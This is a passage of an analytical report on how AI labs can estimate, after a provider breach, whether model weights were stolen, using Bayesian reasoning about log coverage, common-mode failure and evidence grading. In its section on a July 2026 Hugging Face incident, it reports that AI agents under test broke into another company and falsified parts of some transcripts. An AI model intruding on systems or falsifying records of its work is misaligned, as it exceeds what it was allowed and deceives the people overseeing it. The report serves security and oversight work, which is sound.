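Since 2025, tenants have also been able to get attestations of the software on their rented machines. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how a tenant can use these machines to shut out its own engineers too, which helps close the route through lab staff accounts. However, AWS designs and runs the hardware that produces these attestations. A lab can check the signature itself, but it has to trust AWS's assurance that nobody has compromised the system behind it.

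In 2026 AWS also introduced a mathematically verified component that isolates rented machines from one another and from AWS's operators. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof covers the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. At launch the component was available only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. A lab would still need to show that its own machines ran the verified version on the dates in question.

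One of the seven claims that NCC Group reviewed is that AWS logs every use of its management tools. Redford and Kuan write that AWS's Nitro developers manage this log, so a tenant can't search it. After a breach, a lab could ask AWS for the log entries on the host servers that ran model M, and for the first and last dates those entries cover. It could then compare them with its own records of when those machines started, stopped and moved. Any missing entries would leave a gap in the search and count against the claim that AWS logs every use.

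## Calculating what the absence of traces proves

When a lab has searched every record it can get and found no sign of theft, it can calculate how much this should reassure it. The calculation uses three numbers: how likely a theft seemed before the search, how much of the intrusion the records cover, and how likely those records were to reveal a theft. All three are partly judgements, but the calculation shows which of them the answer depends on.

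### Deriving the rule

Of 1,000 hypothetical labs in the same position after a breach, 200 have lost their weights. Each lab has a log that covers 14% of the period when a theft could have happened, as SK Telecom's firewall logs did, and would reveal 90% of the thefts on the dates it covers. About 28 of the 200 thefts fall on those dates, and the logs reveal about 25 of them. The other 175 thefts leave no trace in the logs. The 800 labs that lost nothing also have clean logs, so about 975 labs have clean logs, and 175 of those (18%) have lost their weights.

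The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the probability of theft before the search (the prior), c the share of the period that the record covers, and d the detection probability. The record would reveal a share cd of all thefts and miss the rest, so the probability that a theft happened and the record missed it is p(1 − cd). The probability that no theft happened is 1 − p. Bayes' rule divides the probability of an undetected theft by the total probability of a clean record:

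Probability of theft after a clean search = p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + 1 − p]

With a prior of 20% and a detection probability of 90%, the rule gives these results:

| Records searched, all clean | Chance that they would miss a theft | Probability of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| One source, 14% coverage | 87% | 18% |
| One source, 50% coverage | 55% | 12% |
| One source, 90% coverage | 19% | 4.5% |
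| One source, full coverage | 10% | 2.4% |
| Two independent sources, full coverage | 1% | 0.25% |
| The same two sources, with a 5% chance that one compromise blinds both | 6% | 1.5% |

Better detection cannot make up for poor coverage. Even if the log with 14% coverage revealed every theft on the dates it covers, the probability of theft would still be 17.7%. The last few gaps are also the most valuable to close, because going from 90% to full coverage almost halves the remaining probability, while the first 14% barely changes it.

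Forensic scientists measure the strength of a finding by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is under one explanation than under another. A clean record is 1/(1 − cd) times as probable if nobody stole the weights as if somebody did. That ratio is 1.14 for the log with 14% coverage, 10 for the one with full coverage, and 100 for two independent sources. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) quotes a European Network of Forensic Science Institutes guideline that requires experts to base any evaluation of findings on a likelihood ratio. Under the guideline, an expert who cannot assign a ratio may not evaluate the findings.

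A Swiss case shows what goes wrong without this comparison. Somebody had thrown a hand grenade at a woman, and the police found no signal from her estranged husband's mobile devices at the scene. The court wrote that this did not necessarily rule out his presence. Biedermann and Vuille (2016), in *Digital evidence, 'absence' of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning*, object that the court considered only the prosecution's side. A missing signal is more probable if he was elsewhere, so it is evidence in his favour. With illustrative probabilities, they get a likelihood ratio of about 10, the same as for the log with full coverage.

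A lab could make the opposite mistake, in its own favour, by announcing that its logs are "consistent with" no theft, when even a clean log covering a single day would fit that description.

### When theft is more likely on some days than others

The rule assumes that a theft was equally likely at any time in the period. If it was not, c should be the probability that a theft, if one occurred, happened on the covered dates. This may differ greatly from the share of days covered.

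Many thieves act early. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) states that the fastest attacks removed data four times as quickly in 2025 as before, and Milburn (2026) reports that the time fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. Suppose an intrusion lasted 300 days and the lab has logs for the last 30, or 10% of the days. If 60% of thieves would have copied the weights in the first 30 days, and the rest were equally likely to do so on any of the other 270, there is only a 4.4% chance that a theft would fall within the logged period.

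Other intruders act late, like the one at SK Telecom, who copied the SIM data more than three and a half years after the first known entry. A lab may also have finished its most valuable model towards the end of the intrusion, in which case recent logs count for more than their share of the days. A lab that doesn't know which pattern applies should calculate the result for both.

The rule also assumes that no trace arises without a theft. Logs contain many suspicious entries with innocent causes, so investigators must follow up each one until they can explain it. Veterinary scientists do much the same when they estimate the probability that a country is free of a disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which covers a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, assumes that every survey is negative, and counts any further tests needed to rule out false positives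 as part of the survey. The rule does not apply while any entry, such as a key request, remains unexplained.

### Why common-mode failure sets the floor

Two sources that each miss 10% of thefts together miss only 1%, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons. The 1% figure no longer holds if a common-mode failure is possible, such as an intruder gaining control of both sources. If there is a 5% chance of such a failure during a theft, the two sources miss that 5% of thefts plus 1% of the remaining 95%, or 5.95% in total. The probability of theft when neither source shows a trace then rises from 0.25% to about 1.5%.

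Adding more sources with the same weakness would barely lower the probability of theft. A third would lower it from 1.5% to 1.26%, and a hundred would lower it only to 1.23%, because none of them can reveal a theft by an intruder who has blinded them all. A third source that this intruder could not affect would lower it to 0.15%. The lab would gain more from one log under separate control than from any number of extra logs at the same provider.

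The 5% has to describe intruders who stole the weights, not intruders in general. Someone who can get past the protections on the weights is probably also better than average at disabling logs, so the right figure may be higher.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, is an example of two sources that failed together. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that should have emitted a sound signal underwater. Ships listened for 31 days and detected nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and that the ships had a 90% chance of detecting a working one nearby. A search of the right area had a 92% chance of success if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only a 72% chance if they survived or failed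 together. They used a weighted average of 77%.

In April 2011 searchers found the wreck in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had probably failed in the crash. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that nobody would have found the wreck if the searchers had ruled out areas already searched.

Stone and colleagues gave the French authorities one map that allowed for working beacons and another that assumed both had failed. They later thought it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of the wreck's location and of beacon failure together. A lab can do the same for theft and blinded logs. In the example with two sources, if a theft happened and both records are clean, there is an 84% chance that the common-mode failure is the reason they are clean. The lab should therefore spend its remaining effort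 looking for signs that someone tampered with both sources, instead of searching them again.

### When a lack of alarms is suspicious

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that a rare shared fault can make additional evidence weaken a conclusion. One of its examples is the police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out the culprit. The example starts from even odds that the suspect is guilty and assumes a 1% chance that the parade is biased so that nearly everyone picks the suspect. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After a certain point, each further witness who agrees makes bias more likely and lowers the probability of guilt.

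If logs are always clean when no theft has happened, additional clean logs either lower the probability of theft or leave it unchanged. Silence from additional alert systems can raise it, because working systems produce false alarms. Suppose a lab has five alert systems, each with a 50% chance of at least one false alarm in a month and a 90% chance of detecting a theft. There is also a 5% chance that somebody has disabled all five, whether or not there was a theft. A month of silence from one system lowers the probability of theft from 20% to 4.4%. A month of silence from all five lowers it only to 14%, because working systems would almost certainly have raised a false alarm by then. A lab should therefore check that its usual false alarms continued throughout the intrusion.

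### Choosing the prior

The prior should reflect what the lab knew about the intruder before searching for signs of theft. The prior is easier to estimate in steps. If there was a 50% chance that the intruder wanted the weights, a 50% chance that it could reach them if it wanted them, and an 80% chance that it copied them if it reached them, the prior is their product, 20%. The lab can use the intruder's earlier targets to help estimate the first probability, and the accounts and machines it controlled to help estimate the second.

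Past cases give only a rough idea of how likely theft is. Mandiant observed data theft in 40% of the incidents it investigated in 2025, up from 37% the year before, according to longform.social. The 40% figure covers every kind of data and victim, so it is probably too high for model weights, which are harder to move than most files. It also leaves out thefts that investigators didn't notice, which biases it downward. The one or two disputed cases of weight theft are too few to give a rate.

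The type of intruder affects both the prior and the coverage. Spies tend to stay hidden for longer than the 2025 median of 14 days reported in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). A lab that suspects a spy should therefore raise its prior and assume a longer intrusion, of which its logs cover a smaller share.

Strong barriers can lower the prior probability of a breach. *Follow the trace* (Vink, 2025) works through an invented case in which a man says that someone else used remote access to download illegal files to his computer. The model starts with a 30% probability that he is right if the computer was well protected, and 50% if it was poorly protected. A lab could similarly lower the prior for weights encrypted under a key that the provider did not hold.

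The lab must not count the same evidence twice. If it chose a low prior because no alarm had gone off, it cannot then use the lack of an alarm to lower the probability again.

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, argue that experts in a trial should supply the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court. This division also suits a breach. The forensic team can report how strongly the records count against theft, and the lab's board, its customers and the government can each apply their own prior. For records with full coverage, the results would be:

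| Prior | Detection probability 50% | Detection probability 90% | Detection probability 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

### Estimating the detection probability

The probability of detecting a theft is the product of the chances that the system logged it, that the entry survived and that the search found the entry. If these are 98%, 97% and 95%, the probability is about 90%, so about one theft in ten would go undetected even though each step is fairly reliable.

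Staged test copies are the best source for the detection rate, but a lab needs many of them. If it stages ten copies and detects them all, the true rate could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, with full coverage, finding no traces lowers a prior of 20% to 6%, compared with 2.4% at a detection rate of 90%. The lab would need to detect 29 copies in a row to support a rate of 90%.

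Stone and colleagues capped every sensor's detection probability at 90%, because manufacturers' specifications and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches. They also thought it unlikely that aircraft and ships would find no floating debris for almost six days, so they assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. A lab has similar reason for caution if its provider quotes a detection rate without describing any tests.

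Staged copies may also be easier to detect than real ones, since the staff who make them have no reason to hide. Biedermann and Vuille make the same point about mobile phones. If the husband would have switched off his devices before an attack, the lack of a signal has almost no value as evidence, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

Suppose a lab starts with a 20% probability that its weights were stolen. Suppose also that half of the possible thieves are careless and a log search would detect 95% of them, while the other half are careful and it would detect 30%. If the search finds nothing, the probability of theft falls to 8.6%, and careful thieves account for 93% of that. A lab that had tested its search only on careless copying would calculate 1.2%.

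The chance of detecting a theft also depends on its size. Estimates of freedom from disease specify a minimum level of infection, because no survey can reliably detect a single sick animal. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls this level the design prevalence. A lab should likewise state a minimum size with its detection probability, such as "90% for a copy of one terabyte", and make a separate estimate for a compressed copy.

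Biedermann and Vuille also recommend that experts write down these probabilities before examining the evidence. Otherwise, a lab that finds nothing and hopes for good news will be tempted to conclude that its logs would have shown everything.

### The objection that such numbers lend false precision

Critics can fairly object that a result such as 2.4% looks like a measurement but rests on guesses. Schramp and Gruber (2026) reviewed thirteen works that calculate likelihood ratios from digital traces and found that nobody had validated any of the methods under the conditions of real cases or yet applied the approach to log data. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, no detection system yet reasons formally about whether its own evidence is complete when an attacker may have tampered with it. Investigators therefore have to supply these estimates themselves.

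Vink replies that experts already make such estimates in their heads, and that recording them involves no more guesswork. Writing them down also lets other people challenge them. Leaving out the numbers carries risks too. Sunde and Franqueira (2023), in *Adding transparency to uncertainty*, cite digital evidence as a leading or contributing cause of wrongful convictions in England and Wales over the previous 15 years.

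A reader should not simply adopt an expert's number either. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) emphasises the importance of test data to someone who wants to work out their own likelihood ratio from an expert's opinion. For a lab, these data would include how many copies staff staged, how they made them and how many the analysts found.

Ranges deal with much of the remaining problem. In the example of two sources with a 5% chance of common-mode failure, the probability of theft was 1.5%. This table changes one assumption at a time:

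| Assumption | Range | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% to 50% | 0.3% to 5.6% |
| Detection probability of each source | 99% to 70% | 1.2% to 3.3% |
| Chance of common-mode failure | 1% to 20% | 0.5% to 4.9% |
| Share of the period that both sources cover | 100% to 50% | 1.5% to 12% |

Coverage has the largest effect here and is the easiest to check, since it depends mostly on dates. A lab that was unsure of its coverage should settle that before arguing about the prior. The probability of theft is 39% with the most pessimistic value in every row and 0.05% with the most optimistic. A lab that cannot narrow its ranges further has no basis for a negative finding, and reporting only a single figure of 1.5% would have hidden that.

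### One breach, two labs

The figures in this example are invented. A provider tells two labs that an intruder has had administrator rights in its control plane, but it cannot say when the intruder got in. Both labs had placed a one-terabyte model with the provider 300 days earlier, so both have to account for that whole period.

Each lab starts with a prior of 20%. Lab B keeps its decryption keys outside the provider, which would justify a lower prior, but if every lab has the same prior, any difference in the results comes from the records.

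A thief could have used any of several routes, and each lab's records cover some better than others. The labs therefore estimate what share of thefts would use each route and multiply it by that route's coverage and detection probability. The sum of the results is the share of all thefts that the records would reveal, and it replaces cd in the rule.

Lab A has 30 days of logs, or 10% of the period, and its provider holds the keys:

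| Route | Share of thefts | Lab A's records | Coverage | Detection probability | Share of all thefts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files and disk snapshots | 45% | Storage log at the provider, which the intruder could edit | 10% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Memory of host machines | 30% | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| Lab staff accounts | 15% | Logins and commands | 10% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Model outputs | 10% | Replies, which nobody has checked for hidden data | 10% | 0% | 0% |
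| Total | 100% | | | | 3.45% |

The provider's key log adds nothing to the storage row, because the intruder could have edited that log too. Lab A's records would miss 96.55% of thefts, so finding nothing in them lowers the probability of theft only from 20% to 19.4%. Even if its logs revealed every theft in the last 30 days, by every route, the probability would fall only to 18.4%, so hiring better analysts to search the same logs again would be a waste of money.

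Lab A could improve its position only with records from someone else. Suppose the provider produced logs for all 300 days that would reveal 80% of thefts from storage and from memory, but there was a 30% chance that the intruder had altered both these logs and Lab A's own. If the provider's logs showed no theft, the probability of theft would fall to about 12.5%.

Lab B keeps 18 months of traffic records with another company, runs its own key service and has tested its alerts with staged copies. Its records cover all 300 days:

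| Route | Share of thefts | Lab B's records | Detection probability | Share of all thefts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files and disk snapshots | 45% | External key log and traffic records | 97% | 43.65% |
| Memory of host machines | 30% | Traffic records | 60% | 18% |
| Lab staff accounts | 15% | Tested alerts on logins and commands | 90% | 13.5% |
| Model outputs | 10% | Tested alerts on recalculated replies | 80% | 8% |
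| Total | 100% | | | 83.15% |

The key log would miss 10% of thefts of stored files and the traffic records would miss 30%, so together they would miss 3%. Lab B has only the traffic records for detecting theft from the memory of host machines, and an intruder working beneath the rented machines might have sent the data out by a route that Lab B's meters don't measure.

These records would miss 16.85% of thefts if nothing could disable all of them at once. But the intruder might have moved from the provider into Lab B's own network, as happened at Fireworks, and taken over its key service and log stores. Lab B estimates a 5% chance of this. That raises the share of thefts missed to 5% + 95% × 16.85%, or about 21%. The probability of theft after a search that finds no traces is then 5%.

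The two labs' results respond very differently to the prior:

| Prior | Lab A after a clean search | Lab B after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 5% |
| 50% | 49% | 17% |

The search barely changes what Lab A believes. The strongest statement it can defend is: "We found no sign of theft in our logs for the last 30 days. We have no usable records for the 270 days before that, so we do not know whether the intruder took the weights."

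Lab B would be about five times as likely to have these records if nobody took the weights as if somebody did. The lab can defend this statement: "Our records cover all 300 days and show no sign that anyone took a full copy of the weights. We think a theft is unlikely, but we cannot rule it out, mainly because our evidence about the memory of the provider's machines is weak." Lab B cannot claim that the intruder never reached the weights, because none of its records would show someone reading the weights in memory without sending them anywhere.

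The statement also specifies a full copy because a compressed one would be harder to detect. If the thief compressed the weights to 125 gigabytes, the traffic records might detect only 30% of thefts from storage or memory, and the alerts on replies might detect 50% of leaks. The probability of theft would then be about 8% instead of 5%.

Lab B can also use the calculation to decide what to ask the provider for. Thefts from memory make up 71% of the thefts its records would miss when nothing has interfered with them. If tested records from the provider raised detection on that route from 60% to 90%, the probability of theft would fall from 5% to 3%. Perfect detection on the other three routes would lower it only to 4%.

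## Outside review, public wording and action when the answer is unknown

Lab B's estimate of 5% rests on dates, tests and searches that its customers cannot check, and both the lab and its provider would like the number to be low. An outside reviewer can make a negative finding more credible, but only if the terms of the review would have allowed the opposite finding. The reviewer needs:

- the raw records, not summaries or a selection made by the company under review;
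- freedom to choose the questions and add new ones as evidence comes in;
- access to the people who run the systems, including the provider's staff;
- the right to publish the limits of the review, including what the company withheld.

If the company chooses the questions, it can leave out the route for which it has no records. The reviewer's clean result will then be accurate but won't show whether an attacker used that route.

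### What METR and Redwood were able to examine

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail.

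OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and took no payment. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the reviewers could state at the top whether the removals mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

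The reviewers received a better sample of records as the review went on. On the first two visits they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample like that reveals little about agents the search missed. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board on which the agents coordinated.

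The reviewers then tested whether this set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is large enough because, if reviewers trace every message in it, the true share is at least 97% at the usual 95% confidence level. A lab's reviewer could similarly pick 100 decryption requests at random and try to trace each one to a planned job.

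Wijk and colleagues also reported that they had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All of these cases were small, obvious tests, and the team wrote that it could not rule out subtler cases.

One weakness of the investigation was its heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators used it because they had too much material to read. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Because the model was both a subject of the investigation and a tool for it, any dishonesty could have distorted the findings. A reviewer who searches a provider's logs with the provider's own search tool has a similar problem if the intruder could have altered the tool.

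The review provides good evidence about how the agents behaved, but almost none about what they did not take. Its scope excluded the extent of the security compromise and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. A reader would need to know which findings CrowdStrike checked and which records it saw before giving that validation much weight.

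A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted reviewers to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US transport accidents. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since a quick, narrow review is better than none, but a negative finding needs a broader one. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

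### Why many investigations leave no written report

Many breach investigations produce no document that a reviewer could check. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with investigators, lawyers, insurers and others, and mainly describes US practice. A company with cyber insurance usually first calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The law firm recommends an investigator from the insurer's approved list, typically at a discount of about 30%. A lawyer, rather than the breached company, often hires the investigator.

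The main reason is confidentiality. People who sue a company in the United States can demand its documents, but they generally cannot obtain communications that its lawyers need to give legal advice. Lawyers hope that an investigation they direct will have the same protection, though courts do not always agree. After a court ruling on a breach report from the bank Capital One, a lawyer told the researchers that about 75% of cases used to end with a written report, but more than 75% now ended without one.

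One investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, and one of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in less than 5% of claims. When investigators do write a report, lawyers may edit it line by line. One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

These accounts come from people with an interest in defending their own professions, and Woods and colleagues did not measure whether the practices made findings less accurate. Some interviewees saw no harm in the practices. Insurance also gives companies with no response plan quick access to investigators they might not otherwise find.

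The study is about lost lessons, but the habits it describes do particular damage to negative findings. If an investigator reports a theft orally, the log entry that proves it may still exist a year later, but a finding of "we found nothing" depends on which records were searched, for which dates and with what gaps, and nobody can reconstruct that without a written account. Missing reports are so common that the lack of one is not suspicious in itself.

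A lab can ask for a factual record of the sources, dates, searches, results and gaps, written so that an outsider can read it, and a separate, confidential document containing the legal advice. The factual record may help someone who sues the lab, but if the lab keeps everything confidential, the public has to take its word. Woods and colleagues discuss two changes that would ease this conflict: legal protection designed for breach investigations, and government-funded investigations like those of the NTSB.

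### Terms to agree with the provider beforehand

After a breach, the provider's lawyers will probably advise it to release as little as possible. The lab has more bargaining power before it signs the contract:

| Term | What the contract should require | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation on request | Within 24 hours of a written request, the provider stops deleting listed logs and keeps the disks of affected machines | LG U+ disposed of one server and reinstalled another before investigators began |
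| Release of raw logs | The provider hands over original entries for the lab's storage, keys and host machines, with the first and last dates they cover | The US Commerce Department received only parts of its audit logs from Microsoft |
| Retention periods | The provider keeps each listed log for a stated time, such as 30 months | Microsoft had no logs of the theft of its signing key |
| Named examiner | Both sides name an examiner and a substitute, who may question staff and publish the limits of the review | METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the last day they were to examine |

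The provider can fairly object that its raw logs contain other customers' data. The examiner could read those logs on the provider's premises and release only the entries about the lab's machines, along with a signed list of the searches. The provider could also remove details that would help an attacker, as long as the examiner may say that a gap exists and whether the removals affected the conclusion.

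A contract clause may fail the first time someone needs it, so the lab can test it once a year by requesting one day of raw logs and noting what arrives and when. Small labs may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms. If a lab is refused, it should record the refusal in its coverage table, because the refusal limits the negative findings the lab can support.

### A scale from "not examined" to "excluded"

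The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert evidence in England and Wales, treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, while "None of the material was present" may not be one. Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, gives the example of an examiner who reports that there were no communications between two people, but knows only that the search found none. There may have been none, the traces may have disappeared by accident, or someone may have removed them.

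Casey also advises against vague wording such as "seems to be" and "could be", and recommends using the words of a fixed scale without adjusting them. He had proposed one for digital evidence more than 20 years earlier. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, set out seven levels:

| Level | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
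| C1 | Highly questionable, for example with missing entries or signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little for a firm conclusion, or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources that agree | Probable |
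| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

In 2002 Casey considered C6 inconceivable at the time. He also stressed that the levels applied to data, not conclusions, because people can draw wrong conclusions from reliable data. Under his 2025 version, investigators assess how well the evidence fits each competing explanation. For a lab, the two explanations are that nobody took the weights and that somebody took them without leaving a trace.

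The scale alone is not enough to grade a negative finding because it does not measure coverage. A signed log might reach C4 but cover only 30 of 181 days. Casey's data include a network log with entries for every quarter-hour, but in one busy quarter-hour it captured 206,760 connections and lost 179,520 (46% of the total) because another device was accidentally limiting the log's traffic.

A scale for negative findings therefore has to combine the protection of the records with their coverage and the results of tests. The statements below are for model M, which the lab in the earlier example placed with provider P on 1 January, 181 days before the provider reported an intrusion. Each describes a different set of invented evidence:

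- Not examined: "We have not yet searched for signs that anyone copied model M from provider P between 1 January and 30 June. We hold logs of storage reads, decryption requests and staff logins. We do not yet know which records the provider has of its host machines and its own staff."
- Undetermined: "We cannot determine whether anyone copied model M from provider P between 1 January and 30 June. The intruder could have altered the logs of storage, snapshots, keys and staff accounts. We have no records of host memory or model outputs."
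- No sign in partial records: "We found no sign that anyone copied model M in storage logs from 1 March to 30 June or snapshot logs from 2 April to 30 June. We have no records of those routes before these dates, and none at all of host memory, staff accounts or model outputs."
- No sign in complete records: "We searched logs of storage, snapshots, keys, host memory, staff accounts and model outputs for 1 January to 30 June, and found no sign that anyone copied model M from provider P. The provider holds the host-memory log, and we have not tested whether it would show a theft."
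- Unlikely: "We think it unlikely that anyone took a full copy of model M from provider P between 1 January and 30 June. Protected logs at two companies cover all the routes we know of for the whole period, and they revealed all 29 of our test copies. Our evidence is weaker for compressed copies and for host memory."
- Excluded by independent evidence: "Nobody could have obtained usable weights from the backup of model M at provider P between 1 January and 30 June. We encrypted the backup before sending it, and the only key stayed in our own key service. The service's log matches an outside auditor's fingerprints and shows no request for the key, from storage, host machines or staff accounts. Someone may have copied the encrypted files, and this finding does not cover other copies of model M."

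Even the last statement is closer to C5 than to C6, because it depends on the encryption and the security of the key service. It is also much narrower than the others. A lab can rarely rule out theft of a model that runs every day, but it may be able to rule out theft of a backup that nobody has opened.

A claim that covers several routes gets the grade of the route with the weakest evidence. If five routes qualify for "unlikely" and the lab has no records for a sixth, the lab can either claim only "no sign in partial records" or limit the claim to those five routes.

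Each statement needs a date and the name of whoever will correct it. Okta told most customers they were unaffected and about six weeks later widened its finding. Microsoft took six months to correct its account of the signing key.

### Anthropic's statements on access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding flaws in software, to a small number of companies. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people were using it. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from details in an earlier leak. They had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

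Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating. The negative part of its statement became firmer as news sites repeated it:

| Account | Finding about Anthropic's systems |
|---|---|
| CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* | "So far", Anthropic had detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems |
| The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* | Anthropic had found no evidence of impact on its core systems |
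| Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* | There was no evidence of impact on core systems |
| SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* | No Anthropic systems were affected, and the breach was contained |

SC Media cites Hackread and attributes its version to an Anthropic spokesperson. Changing "has not detected" to "were affected" turns a fact about what a search found into a claim about what happened, a change the Forensic Science Regulator warns about.

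The CBS News version is the most careful because it is provisional and limited to what Anthropic had detected. Readers still cannot confidently grade it above "not examined", because it gives no period, routes, records or gaps. Leaving these out is understandable a day after the news broke. Anthropic could have improved the statement without knowing any more, for example by writing, "We have begun to search our access logs from the day of release. We have not yet examined the vendor's own records."

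The statement also addressed a different question from the one that worried many people. The group could use the model without compromising Anthropic's systems, so a clean finding about those systems is compatible with two weeks of unauthorised use. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights, but they don't include a finding that it did not.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but does not prove, that it learned of the group from an outside source. If its monitoring had missed the reported two weeks of use through the vendor, a lack of alerts about the same vendor would be weak evidence that nothing else had happened there.

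All four accounts date from the start of the investigation and give no outcome. The April statements are best cited as Anthropic's position at that time.

### Whether to presume theft

Some investigations end with a finding of "undetermined". The company must then decide how to act, and can do so without pretending to know what happened.

In November 2023, an intruder entered Cloudflare's systems using credentials that Cloudflare had failed to replace after they were stolen in the Okta breach a month earlier. According to Cloudflare's account of February 2024, the intruder viewed 120 code repositories and made archives of 76 of them on one of its servers. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the archives had left its network, so it treated all 76 as stolen. It looked for secrets in the code and replaced them, along with more than 5,000 credentials across its live systems. CrowdStrike reviewed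 the intrusion separately.

Cloudflare stated its finding, that it could not confirm a theft, separately from its decision to act as if there had been one. This let it respond fully without claiming more than it knew. The response was also effective because much of the danger came from secrets in the code, and Cloudflare could replace those secrets.

US health-privacy rules turn this choice into a legal duty. Since 2013, they have presumed that improper access to patients' unprotected information is a breach, and the organisation has to notify the patients unless it demonstrates a low probability that the information was compromised. It must consider at least these factors:

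- what the information was and how easily it identifies someone;
- who used or received it;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

The rules do not cover model weights, but they make the breached organisation responsible for missing records. Under a similar rule, Lab A would have to presume theft, because its estimated probability of theft was still 19.4% after a clean search and it could not demonstrate that the probability was low. If the rule required proof of theft instead, Lab A would have nothing to report, and companies would have a reason to keep fewer logs. The presumption is harder to defend where the provider holds the missing logs, because it penalises a lab for records it could not have kept, which is another reason to put log retention in the contract.

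The rules give no figure for a "low probability", so it is unclear whether Lab B's 5% would qualify. A lab can instead set a threshold for each action. An action that costs 10 units and would prevent 100 units of harm if a theft occurred is worth taking when the probability of theft is above 10%, so Lab A should take it and Lab B should not. Both labs should take an action that costs 1 unit and would prevent the same harm, because its threshold is 1%.

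Presuming theft for every purpose also has drawbacks. If Lab B had 20 intrusions like this one and announced a theft each time, about 19 of the announcements would be false alarms. Customers and governments might then ignore the true one. A public presumption also helps extortionists, who can claim to hold weights that the lab has already described as stolen. Staff may stop looking for evidence while there are still logs to save, or take less care of the remaining copies of the weights. Even if one spy agency has the weights, it would be much worse if criminals obtained them too.

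The case for presuming theft is therefore strongest for actions that are cheap, private, or worth doing even if nothing was stolen. A public announcement should state the grade of the evidence, then what the lab is doing as a precaution.

### What to do about weights that the lab cannot recall

If theft remains possible, the lab can try to reduce what a thief would gain from the weights:

| Action | Benefit if someone took the weights | Cost if nobody did |
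|---|---|---|
| Test the model with its safeguards removed | Shows which dangers to prepare for | Staff time, and a dangerous version to guard |
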